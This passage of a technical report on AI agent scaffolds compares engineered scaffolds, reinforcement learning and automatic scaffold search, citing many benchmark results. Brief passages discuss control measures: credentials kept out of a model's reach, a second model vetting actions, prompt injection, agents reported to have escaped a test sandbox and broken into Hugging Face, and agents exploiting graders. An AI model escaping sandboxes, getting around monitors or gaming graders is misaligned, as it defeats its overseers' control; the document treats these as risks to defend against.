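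Li and colleagues also examined 192 responses to failures in matched Terminal-Bench runs. The model started 180 of them, and only 11 were simple repetition. The repetition that Mingbird had to prevent in the smallest model was therefore rare in these models, apart from Kimi's faulty edits. Models have largely learned to diagnose errors through training, but they still need a scaffold that reports errors clearly enough for them to act on.

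### What laboratories have removed

Anthropic has published the most detail about simplifying its own scaffolds. On long projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up its work early when its context window seemed nearly full, which engineers called "context anxiety". The scaffold therefore cleared the window at intervals and started a new session from written notes. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped behaving this way, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

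The next model, Opus 4.6, made another part of the scaffold unnecessary. The Anthropic engineer responsible for it had divided each project into short stages and had a separate evaluator agent test each one. With Opus 4.6, he removed the stages, and the model built a music program in one stretch of more than two hours. He kept the planner, because without it the model built an application with fewer features, and he moved the evaluator to the end. The evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound.

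He concluded that the evaluator is worth its cost only on tasks the model can't do reliably alone, and that each new model can do more tasks reliably alone. This resembles the threshold pattern. He first tried to cut back the scaffold all at once, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better.

Claude Code's system prompt has also become shorter with newer models. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) found that it shrank from 188 to 169 lines when Sonnet 4.5 arrived, and suggests that training had made some corrective instructions unnecessary. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of the prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. For example, engineers replaced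 a strict rule about when to write code comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code. They also removed examples of tool use, which had narrowed what the newer models tried, and moved advice on reviewing code into skills.

*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that older Claude models still get the full prompt because they lack the judgement to work from looser guidance. The team has also removed its dedicated search tools, since the model can search from the command line. Willison quotes similar advice from OpenAI, which found that leaner system prompts for GPT-5.6 raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding runs, so the old instructions were hurting performance in that case.

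These reports rely on the companies' own tests, and a shorter prompt doesn't mean a smaller scaffold. Claude Code has gained memory, skills and many more tools over the same period, and it loads some tool descriptions only when the model searches for them. In an example from Anthropic, letting the model decide what to keep from its tools' results required adding to the scaffold, which had to run the filtering code the model wrote. With this change, Opus 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp, a web-browsing benchmark, rose from 45.3% to 61.6%.

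### What training cannot take over

However capable a model becomes, it only outputs text, so a scaffold still has to carry out its actions. Software also has to supply information that didn't exist during training or that only the user has, though a stronger model may write better queries for it.

Permissions have to stay outside the model because a guarantee can't depend on the model it is meant to restrain. If a model avoids a forbidden action with 99.99% probability at each step, independently, the chance of at least one violation over 10,000 steps is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker can also make a failure more likely than this average suggests by planting instructions in a web page or file the agent reads.

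Anthropic's hosted agents deal with this by keeping passwords and access tokens where the model's code can't reach them. When the agent needs an outside service, a separate program adds the credential to the request. Anthropic's engineers considered giving the agent a token with limited powers, but that would have relied on the model not finding a harmful use for it, and they expected better models to find one. Some permission decisions do use a trained model. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second Claude model judges each action against the user's instructions, though the team acknowledges that it doesn't catch everything.

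Isolation becomes more important as models improve, because a model that is better at finding ways to complete a task is also better at finding gaps in a sandbox. *Agent harness engineering* (Shaket, 2026), an article from the software company Red Hat, cites the agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Red Hat argues that the operating system should enforce the limits, because a model can reason its way around safeguards that exist only in the model. The company sells software for this purpose, but the argument doesn't depend on its product.

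Records also belong outside the model, because shortening the history can lose details. Anthropic therefore stores a log of every event separately from the model and the loop that runs it. If the loop crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. The model can also reread parts of the log that are no longer in its context window, so a poor summary doesn't destroy the original information.

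## What happens when a model is trained inside a particular scaffold?

Some developers of coding agents now run RL inside the scaffold they ship to customers. For the models in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, every RL rollout uses the same tools, message format and control loop as the product, so a change to the product also changes the training conditions. Developers do this because a model trained in a simplified copy of the scaffold encounters unfamiliar tools and prompts when customers use it, a problem that Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForgeRL*, call a train–deploy mismatch.

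The drawback is that the model learns only from the text that one scaffold produces. Another scaffold would present the same state of a task differently, and the model has had no reinforcement learning on that version. Its skill may still carry over, and testing the model in a second scaffold shows how much.

Let S(A, B) be the score of a model that did its RL in scaffold A and runs in scaffold B, and let S(0, B) be its score in B before RL. Two gains then need separate names:

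home gain = S(A, A) − S(0, A)

transfer gain = S(A, B) − S(0, B)

The gains that Peng and colleagues measured in mini-swe-agent, for example, are home gains.

### One model trained in three products

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, measured home gains in three scaffolds. The team, from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, took Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights, and trained one copy in OpenHands, one in Claude Code and one in OpenCode. All three copies had the same starting weights, 2,699 repair tasks and eight rollouts per task. The team did not modify the control flow of the scaffolds, and it recorded the model's tokens through a gateway like the one in *GLM-5*. The table gives resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, in per cent, and includes two other models that the team tested under the same conditions:

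| Scaffold | Before RL | After RL | Home gain | Qwen3.6 (next base model) | KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 64.0 | 70.4 | 6.4 | 67.4 | 67.0 |
| Claude Code | 62.4 | 68.2 | 5.8 | 63.4 | 66.8 |
| OpenCode | 57.2 | 66.6 | 9.4 | 60.6 | 64.8 |

OpenCode had the lowest starting score and the largest gain, so RL narrowed the gap between the best and worst scaffolds from 6.8 points to 3.8. Training also raised scores more than switching to the next generation of the base model would have. The trained model leads Qwen3.6 by more than Qwen3.6 leads Qwen3.5 in Claude Code (4.8 points against 1.0) and OpenCode (6.0 against 3.4), but not in OpenHands (3.0 against 3.4), contrary to Du and colleagues' claim.

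The gains are probably somewhat too high, because the team tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified at intervals during training and reported the best result, which favours lucky scores. The OpenHands copy finished at 68.6%, which would make its gain 4.6 points and its lead over Qwen3.6 only 1.2 points. The team also trained each copy only once. The starting score depends on details of the setup, since Yang and colleagues listed the same Qwen3.5 model at 69.2% in OpenHands, about 5 points above the team's starting score.

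Du and colleagues did not run any of the three trained copies in another scaffold, so their experiment does not measure whether training gains transfer. Their only evidence on transfer comes from KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, which another company made from Qwen3.6 with supervised fine-tuning and RL. It beat Qwen3.6 by 3.4 points in Claude Code and 4.2 in OpenCode, but trailed it by 0.4 in OpenHands. Du and colleagues conclude that a gain made under one control flow may not carry over to another.

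However, lack of practice in OpenHands may not be the explanation. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT team, 2026) lists both Claude Code and OpenHands among the model's training scaffolds, although the Dev version may have been trained differently.

### Habits that move into the weights

RL can teach self-checks that engineers would otherwise write into the scaffold, and Du and colleagues measured how far it did so. They compared 420 rollouts from the start of the OpenHands run with 420 from the end:

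| Behaviour | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads a file after editing it | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Reproduces the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Files opened before the first edit | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Solves the task despite a failed command | 63.9% | 66.8% |
| Tool requests with a faulty format | 1.07% | 0.15% |

After this training, which rewarded only passing the tests, telling this model to reread each edited file would be nearly redundant in this scaffold. Recovery from errors improved much less, and Yu and colleagues also found that it was their agents' weakest skill after RL.

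The new habits use more compute. With RL, the average rollout in OpenHands grew from 47 turns to 83 and from 43,500 tokens to 90,900. In Claude Code, the same model on the same tasks went only from about 41,000 tokens to 51,000. On the validation issues, RL also raised the share of attempts that repeated themselves until the budget ran out, from 1.6% to 5.4%. The scaffold could stop those attempts earlier with a rule that detects repetition.

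The model learned, in part, to prefer particular tools. In OpenHands, requests to the built-in file viewer rose from 14.5% of all tool requests to 24.6%, while reading files through shell commands fell from 20.1% to 9.7%. In Claude Code, the share of the dedicated file tools fell from 37.8% to 32.0%. The two scaffolds offer different tools, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but training from the same starting weights clearly shifted tool use in different directions.

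Delegation and memory can in principle move into the weights in the same way. The model writes both the request that starts a subagent and the summary of a long history, so a reward can make either more or less likely. Current training systems don't handle either one well. Du and colleagues keep a subagent's tokens out of the main rollout, and they leave out histories that the scaffold has shortened, because the recorded tokens no longer match. The model can still get credit for deciding to delegate but not for the subagent's work, and it presumably gets little practice in choosing what to keep in a summary.

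When a product scaffold shortens a history or starts a subagent, one session splits into several training samples that share an outcome but begin with different text. This makes GRPO's group average hard to define, so the KwaiKAT team uses PPO instead. During training, PPO's second network also receives information that the agent lacks, such as the final test results and the later turns, which helps it attribute a failure to a particular step.

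### When the tools change after training

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, tested how well a trained skill survives a change of tools. They used ALFWorld, the text-based game of household tasks, and gave the agent one of three levels of support:

- **Low:** a one-line description of each tool.
- **Medium:** the same descriptions, plus a list at every step of the tools that can be used at that point.
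- **High:** the same list, full descriptions of when each tool works and what it is for, and a reminder of what the agent is carrying.

They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights at each level, using GRPO and GiGPO, which also compares actions that different rollouts took from the same situation. Then they changed the tools without further training. The mild change gave all 13 tools and their parameters new names, so that "Go" became "NavigateTo". The strong change also merged the 13 tools into five, each with a parameter that selects the operation. In both cases the prompt described the new tools correctly. Success rates, in per cent, were:

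| Model and algorithm | Support | Original tools | Renamed | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | Low | 56.0 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| | Medium | 61.7 | 53.2 | 24.3 |
| | High | 69.7 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| 3B, GiGPO | Low | 65.6 | 63.4 | 30.8 |
| | Medium | 83.2 | 76.4 | 56.4 |
| | High | 82.1 | 80.0 | 71.0 |
| 7B, GRPO | Low | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| | Medium | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| | High | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
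| 7B, GiGPO | Low | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| | Medium | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
| | High | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

Most models coped with new tool names, but the 3B model trained with GRPO and low support lost almost two thirds of its score. After the tools were merged, all four models trained with low support lost more than half of theirs. Among them, the 7B model trained with GRPO fell to 2.7%, below the 13.5% that the same model scored with the merged tools without any RL. The four models trained with high support kept between 68% and 87% of their scores. Medium support gave mixed results, and the 7B model trained with GRPO held up better with medium support than with high.

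Scores with the original tools poorly predicted performance after the merger. The 7B model trained with GiGPO scored 81.0% with low support and 86.9% with high support before the merger, but the two were 36 points apart afterward. The model with low support had stopped following the descriptions in its prompt. It invented plausible tools such as "GoTo" and "GoToLocation", and 81.2% of its requests had an invalid format. With high support, 95.7% of requests had a valid format, though about a third of those were for actions that were impossible at that moment.

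The numbers come from small models of an older generation. The list of usable tools comes from the game's simulator, and an engineer working on a real code repository has no such list. The models also kept their level of support during the test, so the scores reflect both what they had learned and the help the scaffold was still giving them. The pattern was similar on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where a model trained using GiGPO with low support fell from 54.7% to 33.5% when the tools changed.

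### Training in several scaffolds

The KwaiKAT team describes three ways a model can become dependent on its scaffold. It can come to rely on one format for tool requests, one arrangement of the history, or a control flow that tells it when to reflect and when to stop. The obvious remedy is to vary all three during training.

Yu and colleagues compared the two approaches with a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model on ClawEval, a set of everyday office tasks. They trained one copy only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight scaffold, and another in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw (a much larger personal-assistant scaffold) and OpenAI's Codex. Success rates on one attempt, in per cent, were:

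| Training | In ZeroClaw | In OpenClaw | In Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training a model only in ZeroClaw raised its score by 13.5 points in that scaffold and by 3.3 and 4.6 points in two others. These gains come from supervised fine-tuning as well as RL. The skill carried over in part, but training in the other scaffolds directly raised scores there considerably more.

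Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They split the scaffold into five parts (system prompt, tools, format of the results, context management and workflow) and wrote three versions of each, for 243 possible scaffolds. They chose 18 for training, so that every pairing of versions from two different parts occurs equally often. On their benchmark of office-style tasks, a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model trained with RL in the standard scaffold scored 59.8% in that scaffold, 48.1% on average in 18 scaffolds it had never seen, and 46.0% in Claude Code. With the same amount of RL spread over the 18 training scaffolds, it scored 59.6%, 58.6% and 49.6%.

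Training on varied scaffolds therefore barely lowered performance in the original training scaffold, and it removed most of the performance drop in scaffolds that combined familiar parts in new ways. It helped less in Claude Code, which shares none of those parts. More variety was not always better. In a test with a 4-billion-weight model, training on all 243 scaffolds gave worse results than training on the selected 18, even though the 243 included the ones used in the test.

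Developers disagree about which scaffolds to train in. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes finished products as a poor fit for RL because their safeguards and long instructions steer the model, and their parts are too interdependent to vary one at a time. MiMo's developers train in small scaffolds assembled from interchangeable parts. The KwaiKAT team uses mini-swe-agent for a clean signal and adds products such as Claude Code and Codex because customers will use the model in them. The scaffold still matters under either approach. In *Harness-S* (2026), a training method that uses several related scaffolds kept its lead over other methods in Claude Code and OpenClaw, but the model still scored lower there than in its home scaffold.

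*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller effects. The team used RL to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on recorded rollouts from Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the average gain in these four scaffolds was 0.5 or 0.8 points, depending on how the team calculated the advantages. In a fifth scaffold that was new to the model, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. Averaged over all versions of the model, the best of the four scaffolds scored 7.1 points higher than the worst.

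The model solved only 2% to 9% of the issues and learned from a fixed set of old rollouts instead of producing new ones as it improved, so these gains may be unusually low. The study also has no copy trained in a single scaffold, so it can't show whether variety helped.

Le and colleagues' two calculations can give different results when training mixes scaffolds. Suppose a model attempts a task four times in scaffold A and passes every time, and four times in scaffold B and fails every time. If the algorithm compares attempts only within one scaffold, all eight advantages are zero. If it pools them, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each attempt in A gets +1 and each attempt in B gets −1. Pooling produces a training signal, but that signal may only reflect that A is the better scaffold. For this reason, *ClawGym II* (2026), which trains one model in OpenClaw and Claude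 Code together, compares attempts only within the same task and scaffold. In Le and colleagues' data, pooling gave every rollout a nonzero advantage, compared with 45% of rollouts without pooling, and brought no consistent benefit in the new scaffold.

### The position of outside developers

A company that trains the model and writes the scaffold can adjust each to the other, while a developer who builds a scaffold around someone else's closed model can only add support after training. Kim and colleagues tested the second situation by training models with low support and evaluating them with high support. For the 7B model trained with GRPO, the extra support barely changed the score (55.6% before, 55.4% after), while a copy trained with high support reached 77.9%, which is 22.5 points higher. With GiGPO the gap was 4.7 points, so its size depends heavily on the training method.

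A short period of further RL with the new support, a fifth of the original amount, raised the 3B model with GiGPO from 67.6% to 75.9%. A copy that had high support from the start reached 82.1%. This further training requires access to the weights. Training in a home scaffold may also explain part of the 27-point gap that Li, Zhou and colleagues found between Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands and in Pi, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this by retraining the model.

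Developers with open models can train them in a product's scaffold, but this takes more engineering. In sessions of about 200 turns, the KwaiKAT team found that roughly 40% of samples had the token mismatch described in *GLM-5*. Yu et al. and Du et al. have published software that records the model's original output in several scaffolds. Companies also have a reason to limit a model's dependence on one scaffold, since customers may prefer another product. Laguna's supervised fine-tuning included 1.3 billion tokens of agent sessions from OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent.

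### Why the shares do not add up

Kim and colleagues' 7B model scored 7.4% with low support and no RL, and 77.9% with high support and GRPO. The scaffold accounts for 31% of that 70.5-point gain if it is added first, and none of it if RL comes first. Adding high support first raises the score by 21.6 points, to 29.0%, and RL adds the other 48.9. Running RL first, with low support, adds 48.2 points, and moving to high support then lowers the score by 0.2. The remaining 22.5 points appear only when RL runs with high support already in place, so they belong to neither factor alone.

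RL's share of the gain also differs between scaffolds when the training is the same. In Yu and colleagues' study, the model trained in several scaffolds gained 16.0 points in ZeroClaw and 20.3 in Codex. RL accounted for 4.0 of those points (25%) in ZeroClaw and 11.4 (56%) in Codex, and the imitation training before it accounted for the rest.

A trained agent's resolve rate should be reported with both the scaffold used for its RL training and the scaffold used for the test. A complete comparison of three scaffolds would have twelve scores, because the untrained model and three copies, each trained in a different scaffold, would all be tested in all three. Du and colleagues measured six of these. The other six are the scores of each trained copy in the two scaffolds it was not trained in.

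## Can a program design the scaffold instead of an engineer?

Outside developers cannot retrain a closed model, but they can have a program improve the scaffold around it. The program runs the agent, measures the results and keeps the changes that help, so it learns from experience much as RL does. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, write both kinds of learning as one problem:

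maximise J(θ, φ) = E[ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from π_θ(· | x, φ)

As before, x is a task, r is the reward and θ is the model's weights. We also write y for the agent's output and φ for the text and code around the model, from a single prompt to a whole scaffold. RL usually changes θ and leaves φ alone, and automatic scaffold design does the reverse. RL can calculate which small change to each weight should raise the reward. No such calculation exists for a line of code, so the program designing the scaffold has to try an edit and measure the result.

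### The search loop

A search starts with a simple scaffold and a set of development tasks. The program runs the agent on the tasks and saves the scores and transcripts. A proposing model, usually a strong coding agent, reads them, looks for recurring failures and edits the scaffold. It might rewrite an instruction, add a tool or make the loop run the tests before stopping. The program then tests the new version, keeps the best version so far and repeats.

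The model proposing changes to the scaffold has to work out whether a failure came from the scaffold or from the model using it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, suggest comparing what the model intended with what happened. If the model found the right fix but the editing tool rejected its format, the scaffold is at fault. If every tool worked and every attempt got the logic wrong, editing the scaffold will probably not help. They also warn against reacting to a single failure, because it may be an accident, in which case a rule to prevent it would only lengthen the prompt.

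*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to propose new scaffolds. The agent had unusually full evidence, with a folder for every earlier scaffold containing its source code, scores and complete transcripts. One evaluation could produce up to 10 million tokens, so the agent searched the folders with ordinary commands. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. A typical run tested about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds.

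On a text classification task, the proposer designed much better scaffolds when it could read the transcripts. The median scaffold scored 50.0% on the search data with transcripts, compared with 34.6% when the proposer had only code and scores, and 34.9% when it had code, scores and written summaries of the runs.

### What Meta-Harness found

Lee and colleagues ran searches for three kinds of work. The table compares the resulting scaffolds with hand-written ones (scores in per cent):

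| Test | Hand-written scaffold | Its score | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, 3 datasets | ACE | 40.9 | 48.6 |
| Text classification, 9 new datasets | ACE | 70.2 | 73.1 |
| Competition mathematics, 5 models | keyword search | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| TerminalBench-2, Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminus-KIRA | 74.7 | 76.4 |
| TerminalBench-2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Terminus-KIRA | 33.7 | 37.6 |

In text classification, the model sees labelled examples one at a time, and the scaffold decides what to store and what to show the model later. The gain on the first three datasets came from two of them, which involve predicting criminal charges and diseases. On the third, a chemistry task, the new scaffold scored slightly below ACE. It used about 11,000 tokens of context, compared with 51,000 for ACE.

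For mathematics, the scaffold fetched similar problems from a collection of at least 500,000 solved ones. The team chose the scaffold based on its results with one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, and ran it unchanged with four others. All five models scored higher than they did without the collection, by 1.6 to 8.7 points. This is good evidence that a scaffold can transfer between models. However, ordinary keyword search already provided 3.4 points of the 4.7-point average gain.

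The TerminalBench-2 result is the weakest evidence of general improvement because the team used the same 89 tasks for both searching and scoring. The team argued that the benchmark was too small to split and checked the code for strings that gave away particular tasks. With Opus 4.6, the lead over Terminus-KIRA, one of the scaffolds the search started from, is one or two tasks.

### Prompt search compared with RL

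In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) limited the search to prompts and compared their method directly with GRPO. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts. In each round it picks one, runs it on a few training tasks and collects the transcripts along with written feedback, such as compiler errors. A model then works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same tasks, GEPA scores it on a validation set and adds it to the pool. To avoid refining only one idea, GEPA picks from all the prompts that are best on at least one task, excluding any that another prompt dominates.

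One prompt was for a system that answers questions by searching twice. The original prompt told the model only to write the second query from the question and a summary of the first search. GEPA's version told it to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the second query should name the region.

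The comparison used Qwen3-8B and gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts per task:

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (two-step questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
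| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA raised scores by 9.6 points on average, compared with 3.7 for GRPO. It used most of its rollouts to choose between prompts and needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on training tasks to reach its best result. Prompts written for Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

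The largest gaps may be due as much to weak RL runs as to GEPA. GRPO gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, so it hardly learned either task. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, though they report a similar result with full fine-tuning. GEPA was strongest where a written instruction could supply a missing procedure, such as what to search for next. GRPO scored higher on AIME, where the model presumably already understood what the task required.

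### Later comparisons

Later results vary more by task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search was competitive and GRPO did better on some tasks. It recommends distinguishing how quickly a method finds a behaviour from whether it can produce that behaviour at all, since success with few rollouts is evidence only of speed.

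Tiwari and colleagues, who include GEPA's first author, conclude that prompt search alone typically cannot match the gains from changing weights. They alternated the two methods. Every six steps of RL, GEPA wrote a new set of prompts for the current model, and the team split the rollouts for each problem among them. This reached the best score of RL alone in a third of the training steps on predicting the output of code and checking claims, and in about 70% of the steps on mathematics. Final scores estimated from fitted curves were 3 to 8 points higher than with RL alone, although these estimates partly extrapolate beyond the training runs.

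The combined method also changed the weights less, which helped later learning. A model trained with RL on mathematics scored near 0% after a second round of RL on checking claims. A model that had learned mathematics with the combined method did almost as well in the second round as one with no earlier training. The team thinks the prompts absorbed what was specific to the first task.

Prompt search can also fail outright:

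- *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to make Qwen3-8B approve of users' actions as often as people do. In about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA never found a better instruction than the original.
- With a budget of 250 evaluations, 15 of 21 GEPA runs in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) returned the starting prompt unchanged. With 1,000 evaluations, 5% did.
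- *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a rise from 85.2% to 90.8% on 500 mathematics problems with a DeepSeek model. The winning prompt told the model to output only the final answer after reasoning, so the gain may owe more to how the model presented answers than to better mathematics.

### Scaffolds for unseen games

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tests whether a model can write a whole scaffold and then improve it. The test uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of games on coloured grids in which the player has to discover the controls, rules and goal without instructions. The score for a level falls with the square of the number of actions taken, so matching the human baseline earns 100 and taking twice as many actions earns 25. Later levels count for more.

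Each model worked in OpenCode to build a scaffold, then played five development games through it. It received the scores, transcripts and costs and revised the code, then did both again. The researchers tested all three versions on those five games and on 20 others that the model never saw while revising. They ran three independent attempts for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, for a total of 27 series, 81 versions and 2,025 game evaluations.

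The first versions scored between 0 and 97 on the unseen games, with an average of 24.5. After two revisions, the average had risen by 8.42 points on the development games and 2.80 on the unseen ones. The 95% interval for the gain on unseen games runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may not have helped there on average. Fifteen series improved and 12 got worse. One scaffold's scores had a standard deviation of 4 points across ten tests without changes, so many of the small changes may be noise. Repeated tests confirmed one gain of about 31 points and one loss of about 17.

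Nobody picked the best-looking version in the main comparison, so lucky selection cannot explain the 5.62-point gap between the two averages. The models probably fitted their edits to the five games. They also never left a scaffold unchanged, although the instructions allowed it, and every revision changed at least 84 lines, with a median of 449. Using whichever of the three versions scored best on the development games would have raised the gain on unseen games to 4.53 points, with an interval of 0.81 to 8.68, and cut the number of losses from 12 to 5. Lehmann and Vahdati devised that rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

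The average may have been disappointing partly because the instructions asked for economical use of computation as well as high scores. The average cost per game fell from $10.30 to $7.57, and in one series GPT-5.6 Sol's revisions cut the cost from $31 to $7 while the score fell from 44 to 22. Better scaffolds were possible. With the same Opus 5 setting, Tycho, a scaffold that people steered, reached 100 on every public game, while the models' own final versions averaged 40 on the unseen ones. Tycho's developers did have an advantage, because they used the full public set when choosing its strategy.

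### Where scaffold search helps

A program can also make several attempts at each task and choose one, instead of improving the scaffold. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models, allowing five rounds of evolution or five attempts per task. Without access to the tests, one attempt in the starting scaffold solved 68.2% of tasks on average. Making five attempts and letting the model choose one solved 72.3%, while the evolved scaffold solved 67.4%. In a separate experiment, the team evolved the scaffold on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose a version and tested it on the remaining 34. The average on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

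Reusing an evolved scaffold would take less compute than making five attempts at every new task, but the search here found no improvement to reuse. The test was small, with only five rounds of search, so it could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, found substantial gains on unseen tasks when the starting scaffold was poor. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that a search achieves:

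g = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

Claude Opus 5, working in OpenCode, raised the score on questions about documents from 34% to about 76%, closing 0.63 of the gap to a perfect score. On Terminal-Bench it raised the score from 24% to about 46%, closing 0.29 of the gap. GPT-5.6 Terra closed 0.14 and 0.04 of the gap on the same two tests. The starting scaffolds were deliberately untuned and left obvious room for improvement, which probably explains much of the contrast with the results of Wang, Zhu and colleagues. The models proposing the changes were also newer. On the document questions, the share of the gap closed rose from 0.03 to 0.49 across five successive GPT releases.

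Searching for a better scaffold within a single unfamiliar game worked much better than transferring one between games. Wang, Zhu and colleagues let agents rewrite their memory, skills and tools while playing each ARC-AGI-3 game. Compared with agents in a fixed scaffold, under the same limit of 2,000 actions, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. One tool the agents wrote compares two screens. The edits only had to suit the game in progress, so fitting them closely to it was an advantage.

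### Learning in text and learning in weights

A scaffold stores lessons as instructions and code that the frozen model must be able to use. RL stores lessons as changes in the model's probabilities, including habits that nobody could put into words. Lehmann and Vahdati varied which model wrote the scaffold and which model played in it, and found that either one can limit performance. Scaffolds written by GPT-5.6 Sol did not raise the scores of the weaker Terra and Luna models, and scaffolds written by Claude Sonnet 5 scored near zero even when Sol played in them.

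A transcript can provide more information per attempt than a pass-or-fail reward because it can show which command failed and why. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, so 24,000 rollouts give RL at most 24,000 bits (3 kilobytes) about what succeeded. But a model needs training to be able to use the information in a transcript, so the rise across GPT releases is partly a gain from training that appears in the scaffold. In Ursekar and colleagues' runs, models that spent more of their actions reading evaluation output tended to gain less, perhaps because short summaries of each case were enough.

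Deleting one bad rule from a scaffold leaves the rest intact, but restoring an earlier copy of a model's weights removes everything the model has learned since, including what was useful. Lee and colleagues point out that hard-coded answers are visible in code, while overfitting in weights is not. Someone still has to read the code to find those answers, and a typical revision in the ARC-AGI-3 study changed hundreds of lines.

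Scaffold search overfits partly because it selects the scaffold with the highest score. Suppose a search tests 60 equally good scaffolds, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the winner's score will be about 4.6 points too high. Retesting it on the same tasks removes that error, but not the rules that suit only those tasks, so a fair test needs new tasks. Ursekar and colleagues found that the best validation score seen during a search was usually higher than the final test score. Lehmann and Vahdati cite a more extreme case, SEAGym, in which a schedule completed 39 of 40 scaffold updates while success on test tasks fell by 14.5 points.

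RL can overfit to its verifier or to the tools of its training scaffold. Both methods will exploit a grader they can influence, so Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. They also describe systems that accept an edit only if it causes no losses on validation tasks, or use a model to reject rules specific to one task.

Some systems now train the model that designs the scaffold. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learns to edit its scaffold and solve tasks in the same training process. It does about as well as Meta-Harness on the text classification task, without a large outside model proposing the edits.

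## How does the cost of computing affect the choice?

A developer pays for an RL run once and can then use the improved weights on any number of tasks. A scaffold that sends long instructions, checks every step or makes several attempts adds to the cost of every task. Scaffolds also have one-off costs, such as engineers' time or the rollouts of an automatic search, but these are often smaller than the cost of an RL run. GEPA, for example, used far fewer rollouts than GRPO.

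### When a training run pays for itself

If an RL run costs F and saves an amount s on each task, it pays for itself after

N = F / s

tasks. Suppose a run costs $200,000 and lets the developer drop scaffold steps that cost $0.50 per task. It then pays off after 400,000 tasks. A company with 10,000 tasks a day gets there in 40 days, and one with 100 tasks a day needs 11 years. The $200,000 is an illustration. It would buy 100,000 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) at $2 each, which lies within the rental prices of $1.00 to $3.54 an hour behind Brilliantov and colleagues' cost estimates.

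RL can also make an agent more expensive to run. After RL, Song and colleagues' 32B model took 18% more turns per issue and solved 6% more issues. If cost rises in proportion to turns, each solved issue cost about 11% more than before, so the training run can't pay for itself through savings. It makes sense only if the extra solved issues are worth the money, or if getting them another way, such as by making more attempts, would cost more.

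### One bit of feedback from a long rollout

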